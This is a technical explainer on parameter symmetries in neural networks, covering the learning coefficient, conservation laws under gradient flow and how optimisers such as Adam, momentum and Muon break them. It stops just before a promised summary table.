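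In a small ball around a local minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε goes to zero, apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When it is low, a relatively large share of nearby settings is almost as good as the best one.

The coefficient is easy to find when the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of D squares. Each of the D quantities must stay within about √ε of its best value, so the volume shrinks like ε^(D/2) and λ = D/2. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a ten-weight example in the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. λ is 5 if the loss is a sum of ten squares, and 4 if it is a sum of eight, which leaves two weights free. Making ε a hundred times smaller cuts the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰ in the first case and 10⁸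 in the second. In the tanh example, λ is 2 when the correct function needs both neurons, and 3/2 at most values of c when it needs only one.

The learning coefficient, unlike sharpness, is the same everywhere on an orbit. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes the low-loss strip around the minimum about seven times narrower for every small ε, so the exponent stays at ½. Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness therefore does not apply to it.

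Symmetries lower the coefficient λ by ½ for each independent direction, but they lower it equally for all typical solutions, so they cannot favour one of these solutions over another. With 231 weights and 20 rescaling directions, λ is at most 105.5 instead of 115.5, whichever typical solution the network learns. Murfet calls these the "boring generic symmetries" and says there would be little reason to care about them if they were the only source of flatness. Murfet is interested in how the amount and kind of flatness differ between solutions.

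Murfet also considers "symmetry" too narrow a word for this, as the two-weight network illustrates. If the desired output is always zero, the loss is ½(u·v)² and its minima are the two axes, which cross at (0, 0). At the crossing, changing either weight alone doesn't raise the loss. The symmetry direction X = (−u, v) is zero there, so the symmetry guarantees no flat direction, yet every entry of the Hessian is zero. Counting squares from the Hessian would suggest λ = 0, but the true value is ½ because the loss rises when both weights change.

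The name of the coefficient comes from its role in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it as data arrive. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give Watanabe's formula for the total weight that this process places on a region U around a solution. After n examples,

−log Z(U) ≈ n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where Z(U) is the region's weight before normalisation and ℓ is the average loss at the solution. The region with the smaller right-hand side is more probable. Suppose one solution has λ = 4 and another has λ = 5 but an average loss lower by 0.001. Ignoring smaller terms, the simpler solution is more probable as long as 0.001·n is less than log n, which is up to about 9,100 examples. After that, the more accurate solution wins.

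Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could in this way produce a simple but misaligned solution instead of a more complex one that matches the developer's intention. They note that the theorem is about Bayesian learning, and gradient descent need not find the most probable weights. The evidence for a connection between the two is mostly empirical. In transformers with about three million parameters, Murfet and colleagues found that training had four or five distinct stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. Murfet says it remains unclear whether the theory's predictions matter for very large models.

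### Connected valleys of minima

In 2018, two groups found curved paths of low loss in parameter space between independently trained networks. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe continuous symmetry as one explanation. If a continuous symmetry can gradually transform one minimum into another, its orbit is a path of constant loss between them.

Whether such a path exists can depend on the network's width. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches of their orbit, and g cannot change continuously from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, which is not allowed. Any path between them that leaves the orbit must cross a point where u or v is zero, and the loss there is ½ if the desired output is 1.

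A second hidden neuron removes the barrier. The network now computes (u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂)·x, and one can set

u₁ = v₁ = cos t, u₂ = v₂ = sin t.

The sum of the products is cos² t + sin² t = 1 for every t. At t = 0, only the first neuron contributes to the output, with weights (1, 1). At t = 90°, only the second contributes, and at t = 180°, only the first does again, now with weights (−1, −1). Moving along this path applies a rotation, which is one of the invertible matrices that can act between the layers of a linear network.

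Extra neurons can also connect the isolated copies of a minimum that come from reordering neurons. The survey cites a proof by Şimşek and colleagues that, in a tanh network with no redundant neurons, adding one neuron per layer is enough to connect the copies into a single set. The extra neuron allows a gradual transfer of one neuron's function to another, so the connection depends on redundancy as well as symmetry.

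A function-preserving symmetry can only connect networks that compute the same function, but independently trained networks usually disagree on some inputs, even when both fit the training data. A low-loss path between two such networks must pass through many different functions, all of which do about equally well on the training data. Zhao and colleagues therefore caution that symmetry does not relate all the points of a minimum, and that the observed paths may have other causes. One possible cause, based on Cooper's count, is that a network with many more weights than examples can change its function in many ways without raising its training loss.

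## When a symmetry gives a conserved quantity and when it does not

At every weight setting, the gradient is perpendicular to the direction X in which a symmetry starts to move the weights. Under gradient flow the weights have velocity −∇L, so their velocity is perpendicular to X as well:

dθ/dt · X = −∇L · X = 0.

This equation restricts how the weights can move at each moment. It also gives a conserved quantity if X is the gradient of some function h of the weights. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate

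dh/dt = ∇h · dθ/dt = X · dθ/dt = 0,

so it keeps its starting value throughout training. Because the symmetry preserves the loss on every dataset, h stays constant whatever the data.

In the two-weight network, X = (−u, v) is the gradient of h = ½(v² − u²), so gradient flow conserves the imbalance u² − v². In the doubling task, du/dt = −(u·v − 2)·v and dv/dt = −(u·v − 2)·u, so u² and v² both change at the rate −2·(u·v − 2)·u·v and their difference stays constant. Throughout training, the imbalance is 0 for the copy that starts at (1, 1) and 99.99 for the copy that starts at (10, 0.1).

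Training changes the product u·v and preserves the imbalance, while the symmetry does the reverse. More generally, h rises along X at the rate ∇h · X = ‖X‖², the sum of the squares of X's entries, which is positive unless X is zero. A conserved quantity of this kind therefore indicates where a network lies on its orbit, which testing the network's outputs cannot reveal.

### Which symmetry directions are gradients

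X is the gradient of a function h only if, for any two weights θᵢ and θⱼ, the derivative of Xᵢ with respect to θⱼ equals the derivative of Xⱼ with respect to θᵢ. If this holds, such an h exists at least near each weight setting.

Most of the continuous symmetries described so far act linearly, which means that X = M·θ for some fixed matrix M. Ganev shows in *Notes on Gradient Flow and Conserved Quantities* that such an X is a gradient exactly when M is symmetric (M = Mᵀ). X is then the gradient of h = ½ θ·(M·θ). For the two-weight network, M is diagonal with entries −1 and 1, so X is a gradient. If a symmetry adds a constant vector to the weights, X is constant and is also a gradient.

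The table lists the results for common layers, leaving out constant factors.

| Part of the network | Symmetry | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with scores wᵢ·x + bᵢ | Add the same vector to every wᵢ, or the same number to every bᵢ | The sum of the wᵢ, and the sum of the bᵢ |
| Neuron before batch normalisation | Multiply w and b by α | ‖w‖² + b² |
| ReLU neuron with outgoing weights a | Multiply w and b by α, divide a by α | ‖w‖² + b² − ‖a‖² |
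| Neuron with activation zʳ | Multiply w and b by α, divide a by αʳ | ‖w‖² + b² − r·‖a‖² |
| Two linear layers, U·Vᵀ·x | U → U·S, V → V·(S⁻¹)ᵀ | UᵀU − VᵀV |
| Attention head | The same, for the query-key pair and the value-output pair | W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V − W_OᵀW_O |
| Heads that share keys and values | The same, with one S and one T for the whole group | The sum of the QᵢᵀQᵢ, minus KᵀK; and VᵀV, minus the sum of the OᵢᵀOᵢ |

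In the linear case, each column of U holds one hidden neuron's outgoing weights, and the matching column of V holds its incoming weights. Each diagonal entry of UᵀU − VᵀV is one neuron's imbalance. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two neurons' outgoing weights minus the dot product of their incoming weights. A ReLU layer conserves only the diagonal entries, because its symmetry rescales neurons without mixing them. Low-rank adapters conserve the off-diagonal entries too, as in the linear case.

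The matrix UᵀU − VᵀV is symmetric, so with h hidden neurons it has h(h + 1)/2 independent entries. An attention head of size 128 therefore has 8,256 conserved numbers for the query-key pair and as many for the value-output pair. Rotary position encoding reduces the query-key count to 64, because it leaves only one rescaling and one rotation for each of the 64 coordinate pairs. Each rescaling conserves one imbalance, but a rotation is generated by an antisymmetric matrix (swapping rows and columns reverses its sign), so it fails the test. The rotation symmetry of a whole transformer's internal vectors fails the test for the same reason.

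### How the general rule arose

Researchers first found these quantities one architecture at a time. Saxe and colleagues described the conservation law for linear networks in 2013, and Du and colleagues described the imbalance of ReLU neurons in 2018. Głuch and Urbanke write that papers by Du, Arora and their colleagues made them curious about where such quantities came from.

Kunin and colleagues proposed a general rule that a symmetry conserves θ·X, the dot product of the weights θ with the symmetry direction X. This rule gives the correct sums, squared norms and imbalances. However, their theorem also requires θ·(J·∇L) to be zero, where J is the matrix of derivatives of X, and they omit this condition when they summarise the theorem.

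Kunin and colleagues' condition excludes some symmetries that do give a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar construct the network f(x) = w₁·exp(2w₂)·x, whose output stays the same when w₂ increases by g and w₁ shrinks by a factor of exp(2g). The symmetry direction, (−2w₁, 1), fails the condition, but it is the gradient of w₂ − w₁², which gradient flow conserves. Rotations meet the condition, but the quantity they conserve does not constrain training. A rotation moves every point at right angles to its position, so θ·X is zero at every weight setting, whether or not the network is trained.

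People nevertheless often shortened the rule to "every continuous symmetry gives a conserved quantity". *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) repeats a version of this claim in its introduction, although its own count of conserved quantities for linear networks contradicts it.

### Four symmetries and three conserved quantities

The simplest counterexample is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It computes U·Vᵀ·x, where U and V are 2×2 matrices with columns u₁, u₂ and v₁, v₂. Inserting an invertible 2×2 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. The inserted matrix has four adjustable entries, so the network has four independent symmetries.

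| Symmetry | Direction of movement of (u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂) | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale neuron 1 | (u₁, 0, −v₁, 0) | ‖u₁‖² − ‖v₁‖² |
| Rescale neuron 2 | (0, u₂, 0, −v₂) | ‖u₂‖² − ‖v₂‖² |
| Mix the neurons symmetrically | (u₂, u₁, −v₂, −v₁) | u₁·u₂ − v₁·v₂ |
| Rotate the neurons into each other | (u₂, −u₁, v₂, −v₁) | None |

The rotation direction cannot be the gradient of any function h. Following it through 360° returns the weights to where they started, so if it were the gradient of h, h would have to increase the whole way and still end at its starting value.

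This doesn't yet prove that the rotation contributes no law, because a multiple of the direction might be a gradient even if the direction itself is not. Ganev's notes give an example with two weights and the loss ½(u² + v²), which stays the same under rotation. Gradient flow moves straight toward the origin, so the ratio u/v never changes. The rotation direction (−v, u) is not a gradient, but dividing it by u² + v² gives the gradient of the angle of the point (u, v), so the rotation does lead to a conserved quantity. The angle is well defined near any point other than the origin, though a full turn adds 360° to it.

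To rule out a fourth law in the 2×2 network, we have to consider training that switches between datasets, because a quantity that stays constant on every dataset must also stay constant through the switches. Switching datasets is like switching between forward and reverse when parking a car. The car can't move sideways at any moment, but a driver who alternates between the two while turning the wheel can get it into a space beside it, so the restriction on the car's velocity doesn't restrict where it can end up.

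Training can have a similar effect on the 2×2 network. Suppose U and V both start as the identity matrix, so the network returns its input unchanged. The network is trained briefly on data that require a larger first output, then on data that require mixing the two coordinates. Two more phases reverse the first change and then the second. If each phase changes entries of U and V by about 0.1, the function ends up close to where it began, but both matrices have rotated by about 0.01 radians, or 0.6°. With shorter phases, the remaining change in the function becomes negligible compared with the rotation.

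Each phase moved the weights at right angles to the rotation direction, but together the phases moved them along it. So no conserved quantity can measure the network's position in that direction. Marcotte and colleagues prove that the three in the table are the only independent conserved quantities, provided the 4×2 matrix formed by stacking U on V has full rank.

### The size of the gap

Nguyen and Montúfar turn this observation into a general count. Take a network with D weights at some weight setting. Let r be the number of independent directions among the loss gradients for all possible training examples. Let r̄ be the number once one includes the extra directions that come from alternating between examples, as in the parking manoeuvre. (Mathematicians calculate these with an operation called the Lie bracket.) If r and r̄ are constant near the weight setting, then

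- the number of independent symmetries is D − r,
- the number of independent conserved quantities is D − r̄,
- the gap between them is r̄ − r, which is never negative.

The gap is zero exactly when alternating between examples gives no new directions. The count is local, so it includes symmetries that exist only near the given weights.

| Network | D | r | r̄ | Symmetries | Conserved quantities |
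|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2×2 linear network | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| ReLU network without biases: 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons, 1 output | 110 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Two linear layers with h hidden neurons and full-rank matrices have h² symmetries and h(h + 1)/2 conserved quantities. The difference, h(h − 1)/2, is the number of independent rotations in h dimensions. A query-key pair of size 128 without rotary encoding has 16,384 symmetries but only 8,256 conserved quantities, so nearly half of its flat directions put no lasting constraint on training.

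Every conserved quantity does come from a symmetry, at least locally. If h is a conserved quantity, its gradient is perpendicular to every possible loss gradient, so moving the weights along ∇h leaves the loss unchanged. The survey by Zhao and colleagues had listed as an open question whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a symmetry exists in each case, though it may not be a known one.

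### Why physics is different

Rotations give a conserved quantity in mechanics, where forces set acceleration. They are the exception here because the gradient sets the parameters' velocity.

Suppose the weights were the position of a particle of mass m, with the loss as its potential energy. Newton's law would be m·θ″ = −∇L, where θ′ is the velocity and θ″ the acceleration. For a symmetry with direction X, consider the momentum along X, which is m·θ′·X. It changes at the rate

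m·θ″·X + m·θ′·(J·θ′) = m·θ′·(J·θ′).

The first term vanishes because ∇L · X = 0. For a rotation, J is antisymmetric, so θ′·(J·θ′) is zero for any velocity and the particle's angular momentum stays constant. For the rescaling in the two-weight network, the remaining term, m·(v′² − u′²), is generally not zero. This rescaling preserves the loss but changes the particle's kinetic energy, so Noether's theorem does not apply to it.

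Rotational symmetry therefore gives a conserved quantity in mechanics but not under gradient flow in a linear network. Rescaling symmetry gives one in the network but generally not in mechanics, and translation symmetry gives one in both.

In gradient flow, the momentum along X is always zero. Głuch and Urbanke describe gradient flow as the limit of motion with friction as the mass goes to zero, and in that limit Noether's method leaves only the equation θ′·X = 0. When θ′·X is not the time derivative of some function of the weights, they keep the equation as a restriction on the velocity. Training with momentum brings back something like acceleration. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) report in *Transformative or Conservative?*, citing their earlier work, that the conserved quantities are then generally fewer and depend on time and velocity.

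### What the conserved quantities determine

A conserved quantity can help predict where training will end. Nguyen and Montúfar do this for networks that learn to multiply their input by a number α.

In the two-weight network, the final weights must satisfy two equations. The network has learned the task, so u·v = α, and the imbalance still has its starting value h₀, so u² − v² = h₀. If α and both starting weights are positive and training converges to a solution, the final weights are

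u = √[(h₀ + √(h₀² + 4α²))/2], v = α/u.

For the doubling task, the copy that starts at (1, 1) has h₀ = 0 and ends at (1.414, 1.414). The copy that starts at (10, 0.1) has h₀ = 99.99 and ends at about (10.0015, 0.19997). The number and order of examples don't affect these endpoints. If gradient flow then retrained either copy to return its input unchanged, the weights would return exactly to their starting values.

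In the 2×2 network, the corresponding task is to learn U·Vᵀ = α·I, where I is the identity matrix. The conserved matrix H₀ = UᵀU − VᵀV supplies three equations, but the solutions for a given α have four dimensions, so one degree of freedom remains. Nguyen and Montúfar show that every solution with the right H₀ has the form

U = Q·√P, V = α·Q·(√P)⁻¹, where P = ½(H₀ + √(H₀² + 4α²·I)).

Here √P is the positive symmetric matrix whose square is P, and Q is any rotation or reflection of the plane. The possible outcomes form two circles, one for rotations and one for reflections. The starting weights and the data together determine which point on these circles gradient flow reaches, but the conserved quantities alone do not.

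They do fix the singular values of U and V, the factors by which each matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For example, let α = 2 and let H₀ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0. Then P is diagonal with entries 4 and 2. The final U has singular values 2 and √2, and the final V has 1 and √2, whatever Q is. A developer who wanted both matrices to stretch all directions equally could choose starting weights that make P a multiple of the identity, such as weights with H₀ = 0.

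The undetermined angle can affect later training. In this example, if Q is the identity, further training corrects an error in the first coordinate's scale at a relative speed of 5 and an error in the second's at a relative speed of 4. A quarter turn of Q swaps the two speeds. Both networks compute the same function and have the same conserved quantities, so even all of those quantities together do not always determine how a network will respond to fine-tuning.

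### Whether the list is complete

A list of independent conserved quantities is complete if every other conserved quantity is, at least locally, a function of those on the list. For instance, the square of an imbalance is constant but adds no information if the imbalance is already listed. An incomplete list would leave out some of the constraints on training.

The requirement that a quantity stay constant on every dataset is essential, because a single fixed dataset always allows many more conserved quantities. Near any point where the gradient isn't zero, D − 1 numbers can label the separate paths of the flow, and each label stays constant along its path. But finding those labels amounts to solving the training problem, and they change with the data.

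In 2023, Marcotte and colleagues gave the first proofs that a list of conserved quantities is complete. Their method finds r̄ by repeatedly adding the directions that come from alternating between examples, until the number of independent directions stops growing. For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, that number never grows, so the imbalances, one per hidden neuron, are the full list of conserved quantities. The proof assumes that each neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and that no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. For two-layer linear networks, one round of additions is enough, and UᵀU − VᵀV gives all the conserved quantities. For deeper networks, they could only check small examples by computer, and they found no further laws.

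Later results on identifiability can settle some of the deeper ReLU cases, because a network cannot have more independent conserved quantities than symmetries. In the region that Grillo and Montúfar describe, the earlier network with 231 weights and biases has only its 20 rescaling symmetries. Its 20 neuron imbalances are independent, so it has no other independent conserved quantities there.

In 2025, Marcotte and colleagues proved completeness for a single attention head. They also showed that a block has the same conserved quantities with or without a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. They did not settle the case of layers with several heads. Tran and colleagues offered a proof for these layers in 2026, but Nguyen and Montúfar found a step in it unjustified and supplied their own proof, which also covers heads that share keys and values. Their proof relies on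 the result that, under the rank and distinctness conditions described earlier, the function of such a layer determines each head's query-key and value-output products.

A quantity that training conserves in one part of a network on its own is usually still conserved when that part belongs to a larger network, because a change to the weights that leaves the part's function the same also leaves the whole network's function the same. The conservation laws for attention heads therefore hold inside a full transformer. It is harder to show that the larger network has no other conservation laws, because changes in different parts might compensate for one another. Nguyen and Montúfar can rule this out when the function of the whole network determines the function of each part. They use this to obtain a complete list of laws for attention layers, and they use their bound on the number of laws to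 obtain one for many deep networks with activation zʳ.

Deep linear networks do not meet this condition, because the product of several matrices doesn't determine the factors. For L square layers of width d whose overall product has full rank, Nguyen and Montúfar prove only that there are at most (L − 1)·d² independent conservation laws. With three 2×2 layers the bound is 8, while the known formulas give at most 6.

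### Whether symmetric data add new laws

The completeness results assume that the data can be anything. Real training data often have symmetries, for example when a developer adds rotated or shifted copies of every image with the same labels. Fewer loss gradients are then possible, so training might conserve more quantities.

*Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* finds that whether a symmetry of the data gives a new conserved quantity depends on the loss. A finite group of data symmetries generally gives none if the loss is a smooth function, such as the logistic or exponential, of only the dot product of the output and the label. The function's power series has infinitely many terms, which together separate the gradients of the individual symmetric copies of the data. The exceptions are special weight settings, such as those at which the network already has the data's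 symmetry.

Squared error contains only linear and quadratic terms, so averaging over the copies can erase differences between them. Take a network with three weights, f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃, and suppose that each training example comes with its two cyclic shifts, all with the same label. Split the weights into their average and their deviations from it. Averaging the loss over the shifts gives

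d(deviations)/dt = −2β · (deviations),

where β is a single number that depends on the data. All three deviations therefore change in proportion, and the ratio

(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

stays constant. If the weights start at (3, 1, 0), the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. When training has halved the deviations, the numerator and denominator have halved as well, and the ratio is still 0.5.

The data in this example have only three discrete shifts, but the averaged loss has a continuous symmetry, because rotating the deviations within their plane does not change it. As in Ganev's example, the rotation gives a conserved direction. In a test with four random examples and their shifts, the ratio stayed constant to nearly machine precision over 150 steps of gradient descent. Without the shifted copies, it changed by several orders of magnitude more. Finite steps preserve the ratio in this case because each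 step multiplies all the deviations by the same factor.

The paper finds a similar law for a simplified attention layer without softmax. If the layer is trained with squared error on data that includes every rotation of the token vectors, with unchanged labels, gradient flow conserves the space spanned by the columns of the query, key and value matrices. Neither theorem applies directly to the usual training of language models, because their cross-entropy loss is not a squared error and depends on the scores of all possible next tokens, not only on a dot product with the label.

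## How real optimisers break the conservation

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance, but developers train with finite steps, random batches, momentum and weight decay, and commonly with an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately. Each of these changes the imbalance at its own rate. We can compare them on the two-weight network with input 1 and desired output 1, whose loss is L = ½(u·v − 1)², starting from (u, v) = (2, 1). The imbalance Q = u² − v² then starts at 3, and the error r = u·v − 1 starts at 1.

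### Finite steps

One step of gradient descent changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. The new imbalance is

(u − ηrv)² − (v − ηru)² = (1 − η²r²)·Q.

The gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, so the terms proportional to η cancel and each step changes Q by an amount proportional to η². With η = 0.01, the first step takes Q from 3 to 2.9997, and by the end of training Q is about 2.997. Halving η roughly halves the total decrease in Q, because training takes twice as many steps and each step reduces Q by a quarter as much.

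The same calculation works for a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w (bias included) and outgoing weights a. One step changes ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² by exactly

η²·(‖gradient for w‖² − ‖gradient for a‖²).

In a larger network this difference can have either sign, so the imbalance can grow or shrink. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that the error under stochastic gradient descent has a bound proportional to the square of the step size. At a constant step size, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

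Steps of any finite size preserve the sums of a softmax layer's weights across the different options, because the gradients for those options add up to zero at every step.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds −λu to the velocity of u and −λv to the velocity of v. The imbalance then changes at the rate −2λQ, so

Q(t) = Q(0)·e^(−2λt).

Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The table shows the effect of decay alone in two illustrative training runs with constant learning rates.

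| | Learning rate | λ | Steps | Share of Q remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.25% |

If the learning rate fell during pretraining so that its average was half as large, 5% of Q would remain. The formula assumes equal weight decay on both weights.

Weight decay shrinks Q by a factor of e^(2λt), so the new conserved quantity is e^(2λt)·Q. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the possible datasets, every conservation law of gradient flow with weight decay comes from a law without weight decay in this way. One could therefore in principle recover the starting imbalance from the final weights and the decay schedule, but once only 0.25% of the imbalance remains, small changes from other sources can easily be larger than what is left.

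### The size of normalised weights

When a normalisation step cancels the scale of a neuron's weights θ, gradient flow conserves their squared norm ‖θ‖². The gradient g is perpendicular to θ, so by Pythagoras' theorem a finite step always increases the norm:

‖θ − ηg‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without weight decay, the norm can only grow. With it, Kunin and colleagues derived the rate of change

d‖θ‖²/dt = −2λ‖θ‖² + η‖g‖².

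The two terms cancel when ‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2λ/η). At this equilibrium, each step rotates the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, regardless of the data. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the angle is 0.0045 radians (about a quarter of a degree). Because normalisation makes the function independent of the weights' norm, only this rotation changes the function. The starting norm, which gradient flow would preserve, does not affect the eventual rotation speed.

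### Noise from small batches

In stochastic gradient descent, every batch's gradient is still perpendicular to the symmetry direction, so batch noise doesn't affect the imbalance at first order in η. The noise does affect the imbalance through the squared gradients.

In the two-weight network, each step multiplies Q by 1 − η²r², where r is the error on that step's batch. Suppose the labels scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each batch contains one example. After the network has learned u·v = 1, individual examples still have nonzero error, so Q keeps shrinking. With η = 0.01, each step removes 0.0025% of Q on average, and half of Q is gone after about 28,000 steps. At the fine-tuning rate of 0.00002, halving Q would take about seven billion steps.

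*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for scaling and rescaling symmetries. The noise moves the weights towards a particular point on each orbit, wherever on the orbit they start. This point is unique unless the noise vanishes, which can happen when a network fits every example exactly. For normalised weights without weight decay, the point is infinitely far away.

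At the attracting point, the two sides have equal gradient noise but not necessarily equal weight norms. Consider a network a·(w·x) with ten independent inputs of equal variance and random label errors. The noise in the gradient for w is proportional to 10a², and the noise in the gradient for a is proportional to ‖w‖². The noise therefore moves the weights towards ‖w‖² = 10a², whereas weight decay moves them towards ‖w‖² = a². When both act, the balance between ‖w‖² and a² depends on the learning rate, the batch size and λ.

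In experiments on two-layer linear networks, Ziyin and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent reached the predicted solutions, while full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than ten times further from them. They also trained tanh networks, which lack the exact symmetry, to reproduce 40 inputs with one target coordinate noisier than the rest. After 10,000 steps, the hidden features agreed well with the prediction for stochastic training but looked completely different for full-batch training. The theorem also holds for full-batch descent with finite steps, but in practice networks reached the balanced point much more easily with batch noise.

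### Momentum

With momentum, the weights behave like a particle with friction, θ″ + τθ′ = −∇L, where τ is the strength of the friction. For the two-weight network this gives

Q″ + τQ′ = 2(u′² − v′²).

Q stays constant only if both weights always move at the same speed. Starting from rest at (2, 1), v accelerates twice as fast as u, so Q begins to fall. Stronger friction brings the motion closer to gradient flow and makes the change in Q smaller.

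Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, counted the exact conservation laws that hold under momentum. Two-layer ReLU networks without biases have none, and computer checks of random networks with up to four layers, some with biases, also found none. A two-layer linear network with h hidden neurons generally has h(h − 1)/2 laws instead of h(h + 1)/2, as long as h is no larger than the number of inputs and outputs combined. The 2×2 network therefore goes from three laws to one. That law comes from the rotation, which gave no law under gradient flow. The conserved quantity is the angular momentum multiplied by e^(τt), which compensates for friction. If training starts from rest, the angular momentum is zero and stays zero.

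Losing the exact conservation laws has a modest effect at ordinary settings. Marcotte and colleagues trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Without momentum, the imbalance they tracked stayed almost constant except at step sizes close to where training became unstable. More momentum made it drift further, but only within a limited range.

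Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, asked whether conserved angular momentum could slow training. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the rotations of the query-key and value-output pairs account for 580,608 directions, about 0.5% of the total. They focused mainly on Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser without friction. Its total energy is fixed, so energy in the rotations is unavailable for motion that lowers the loss.

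They pretrained GPT-2 models on 500 million tokens, with and without the symmetry. To break the symmetry, they added random, untrained vectors to the queries and values, drawing new vectors for each batch. The table gives the best validation loss from two runs. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient, and SOAP rescales gradients along directions estimated from earlier gradients.

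| Optimiser | With the symmetry | Symmetry broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

The three optimisers that at least roughly respect the rotational symmetry improved when it was removed, and AdamW, which does not respect it, got worse. This fits the theory, but there were only two runs per optimiser. For gradient descent with momentum, Silverstein and colleagues gave the weights an initial velocity so that there would be angular momentum to conserve. A run that started from rest, and so had no angular momentum, reached 3.85, almost the same as the 3.84 reached with the initial velocity, so conserved angular momentum probably does not explain that optimiser's improvement.

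Besides breaking a symmetry, the added vectors give the model a fixed direction, their average, which ECD-trained models used to increase attention to certain tokens, such as those that begin sentences. The benefit depended on the activation function. In a separate set of ECD runs, the average gain was 0.49 with PReLU, the activation used above, but only 0.03 with the more common GELU.

### Adam and sign descent

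Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. If the averages include only the current gradient, Adam reduces to sign descent, which moves each weight by the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss.

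From (2, 1), both gradients are positive, so a step with η = 0.01 leads to (1.99, 0.99) and Q falls from 3 to 2.98. Plain gradient descent lost 0.0003 in its first step, while sign descent loses 0.02. In general, while both weights are positive and the error is too, the new imbalance is

(u − η)² − (v − η)² = Q − 2η(u − v).

The change in Q per step is now proportional to η, so smaller steps do not restore its conservation. Sign descent instead conserves u − v, because both weights move by the same amount. In the limit of small steps, training ends where u − v = 1 and u·v = 1, at about (1.618, 0.618), with Q ≈ 2.24. Gradient flow would end at about (1.817, 0.550), with Q still equal to 3.

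For weights of either sign, sign descent conserves |u| − |v| as long as neither weight crosses zero. This law doesn't carry over to larger networks. Marcotte and colleagues searched by computer for conservation laws of sign descent in two-layer linear networks and attention layers, and found them only in the two-weight case. Adding a second input is enough to remove the law. In the network a·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), different examples can move the three weights in the sign patterns (+, +, +), (+, +, −) and (−, +, −), which are linearly independent, so together they can move the weights in any direction.

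Adam is harder to analyse than sign descent because it has memory. *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* (2026) describes Adam, including its memory, as a continuous motion, but leaves the search for conserved quantities to future work.

In the output layer of a language model, gradient flow conserves the average of the tokens' weight vectors. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam changes each coordinate of this average by exactly −η times the covariance, across tokens, between the averaged gradient and the factor by which Adam rescales it. A token that has not appeared recently has a small gradient that lowers its score, and Adam enlarges this gradient the most. For the output biases, the covariance is therefore typically positive and the average falls.

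Kar tested 12 optimisers for 300 steps on a classifier with 512 classes, a quarter of which never occurred. Adam moved the average weight vector by 0.66, while plain gradient descent moved it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

This common shift does not change the model's predictions, provided the output layer has its own weights and no weight decay. The same rescaling has a second effect that does change them. Kar analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, in a simplified model with only output biases and a token that appears at regular intervals. If each batch has 4,096 tokens, the running average of squared gradients covers about 20 steps, and the token makes up one in 820,000, its predicted probability settles at about 3% of its true frequency. A smaller learning rate does not correct this. When tokens arrived at random, the error for such rare tokens was even larger.

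### Muon and the choice of coordinates

Muon, which developers usually apply to hidden layers, does not conserve the imbalance either. For each weight matrix, it takes the matrix of averaged gradients and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. In the two-weight network each matrix is a single number, so this leaves only the sign of the averaged gradient. Without momentum, Muon is therefore the same as sign descent here and takes Q from 3 to 2.98 in one step.

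Muon preserves the average in the output layer. Each column of that layer's gradient sums to zero over the tokens, and Muon only combines columns, so the sums remain zero. Adam rescales each entry separately, so the columns no longer sum to zero. In practice, developers who use Muon for the hidden layers usually train the output layer with AdamW, so this average still drifts.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied whether optimisers respect the rotation symmetry of a product U·Vᵀ, a related property that holds if training from rotated factors gives the same product at every step. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo (which rescales whole matrices using their past gradients) have this property, as does a version of Adam with one shared scaling factor for all weights. Ordinary Adam does not, because squaring a gradient's entries and then rotating gives a different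 result from rotating first.

The table combines these results, without weight decay.

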